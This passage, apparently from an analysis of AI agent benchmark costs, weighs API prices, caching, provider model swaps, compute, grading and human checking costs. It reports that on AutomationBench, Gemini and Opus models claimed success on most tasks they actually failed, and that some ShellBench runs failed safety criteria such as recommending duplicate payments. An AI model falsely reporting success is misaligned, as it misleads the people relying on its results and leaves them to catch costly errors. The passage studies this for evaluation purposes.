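where the categories are uncached input, cached input, text written to the cache and output. If a leaderboard publishes the four counts and dated prices, readers can apply today's prices to an old run. They can also check how much of a saving came from caching.

Koc and colleagues come close to this by listing the price in each category for all 19 models, dated 18 November or 2 December 2026. But they had to estimate which tokens came from the cache and priced one model at another model's rates, so their costs are not actual bills.

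The provider also belongs in the record, because the same model name doesn't always refer to the same model. When DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the provider Together AI switched to it the same day without changing the name its customers used. A later run under that name could differ from an earlier one in both accuracy and token use, and adjusting for price wouldn't correct for that.

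### What the API bill leaves out

API spending excludes the cost of the machines that run an agent's code. That cost may be small when the agent edits text files, but larger when it has to train a neural network or process several gigabytes of data. ShellBench's estimates also leave out infrastructure, grading and any retries that the researchers couldn't observe. Grading cost money because a language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks.

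Human checking can cost more than the API. On AutomationBench, Gemini reported success on 91% of the tasks it failed, and Opus on 72%. If they also reported success on every task they solved, then for every 100 tasks, a person would have to check about 92 of Gemini's results to find fewer than ten good ones, and about 75 of Opus's to find ten.

That is 9.6 checks per correct answer for Gemini and 7.6 for Opus. Gemini's API cost per correct answer was $12.55 lower, but the additional checking would cancel this out if each check cost about $6.20, or roughly six minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. Gemini could be more expensive to use if checks take longer than that.

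Errors that nobody catches also do harm, and accuracy counts them all the same. A web agent that gives up scores zero, and so does one that books a flight with the wrong credit card. ShellBench's separate safety criteria allow a rough comparison of cost and safety. Qwen 3.8 Flash cost about $0.06 per pass and GPT-6.1 Sol about $0.31, but Qwen failed at least one safety criterion in 26.0% of attempts, compared with 9.7% for Sol.

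That is about 0.70 attempts with a safety failure per successful attempt for Qwen and 0.16 for Sol. Qwen's saving of $0.24 per successful attempt would disappear if each attempt with a safety failure cost the user an average of $0.45. Koc and colleagues didn't measure how severe the failures were. Some were omissions, such as leaving a child's school pickup out of a plan, but others could be expensive. In one task, 40% of attempts failed a criterion that covers recommending a duplicate payment or a wrong invoice total for freight charges, and a single mistake of that kind could cost more than thousands of runs.
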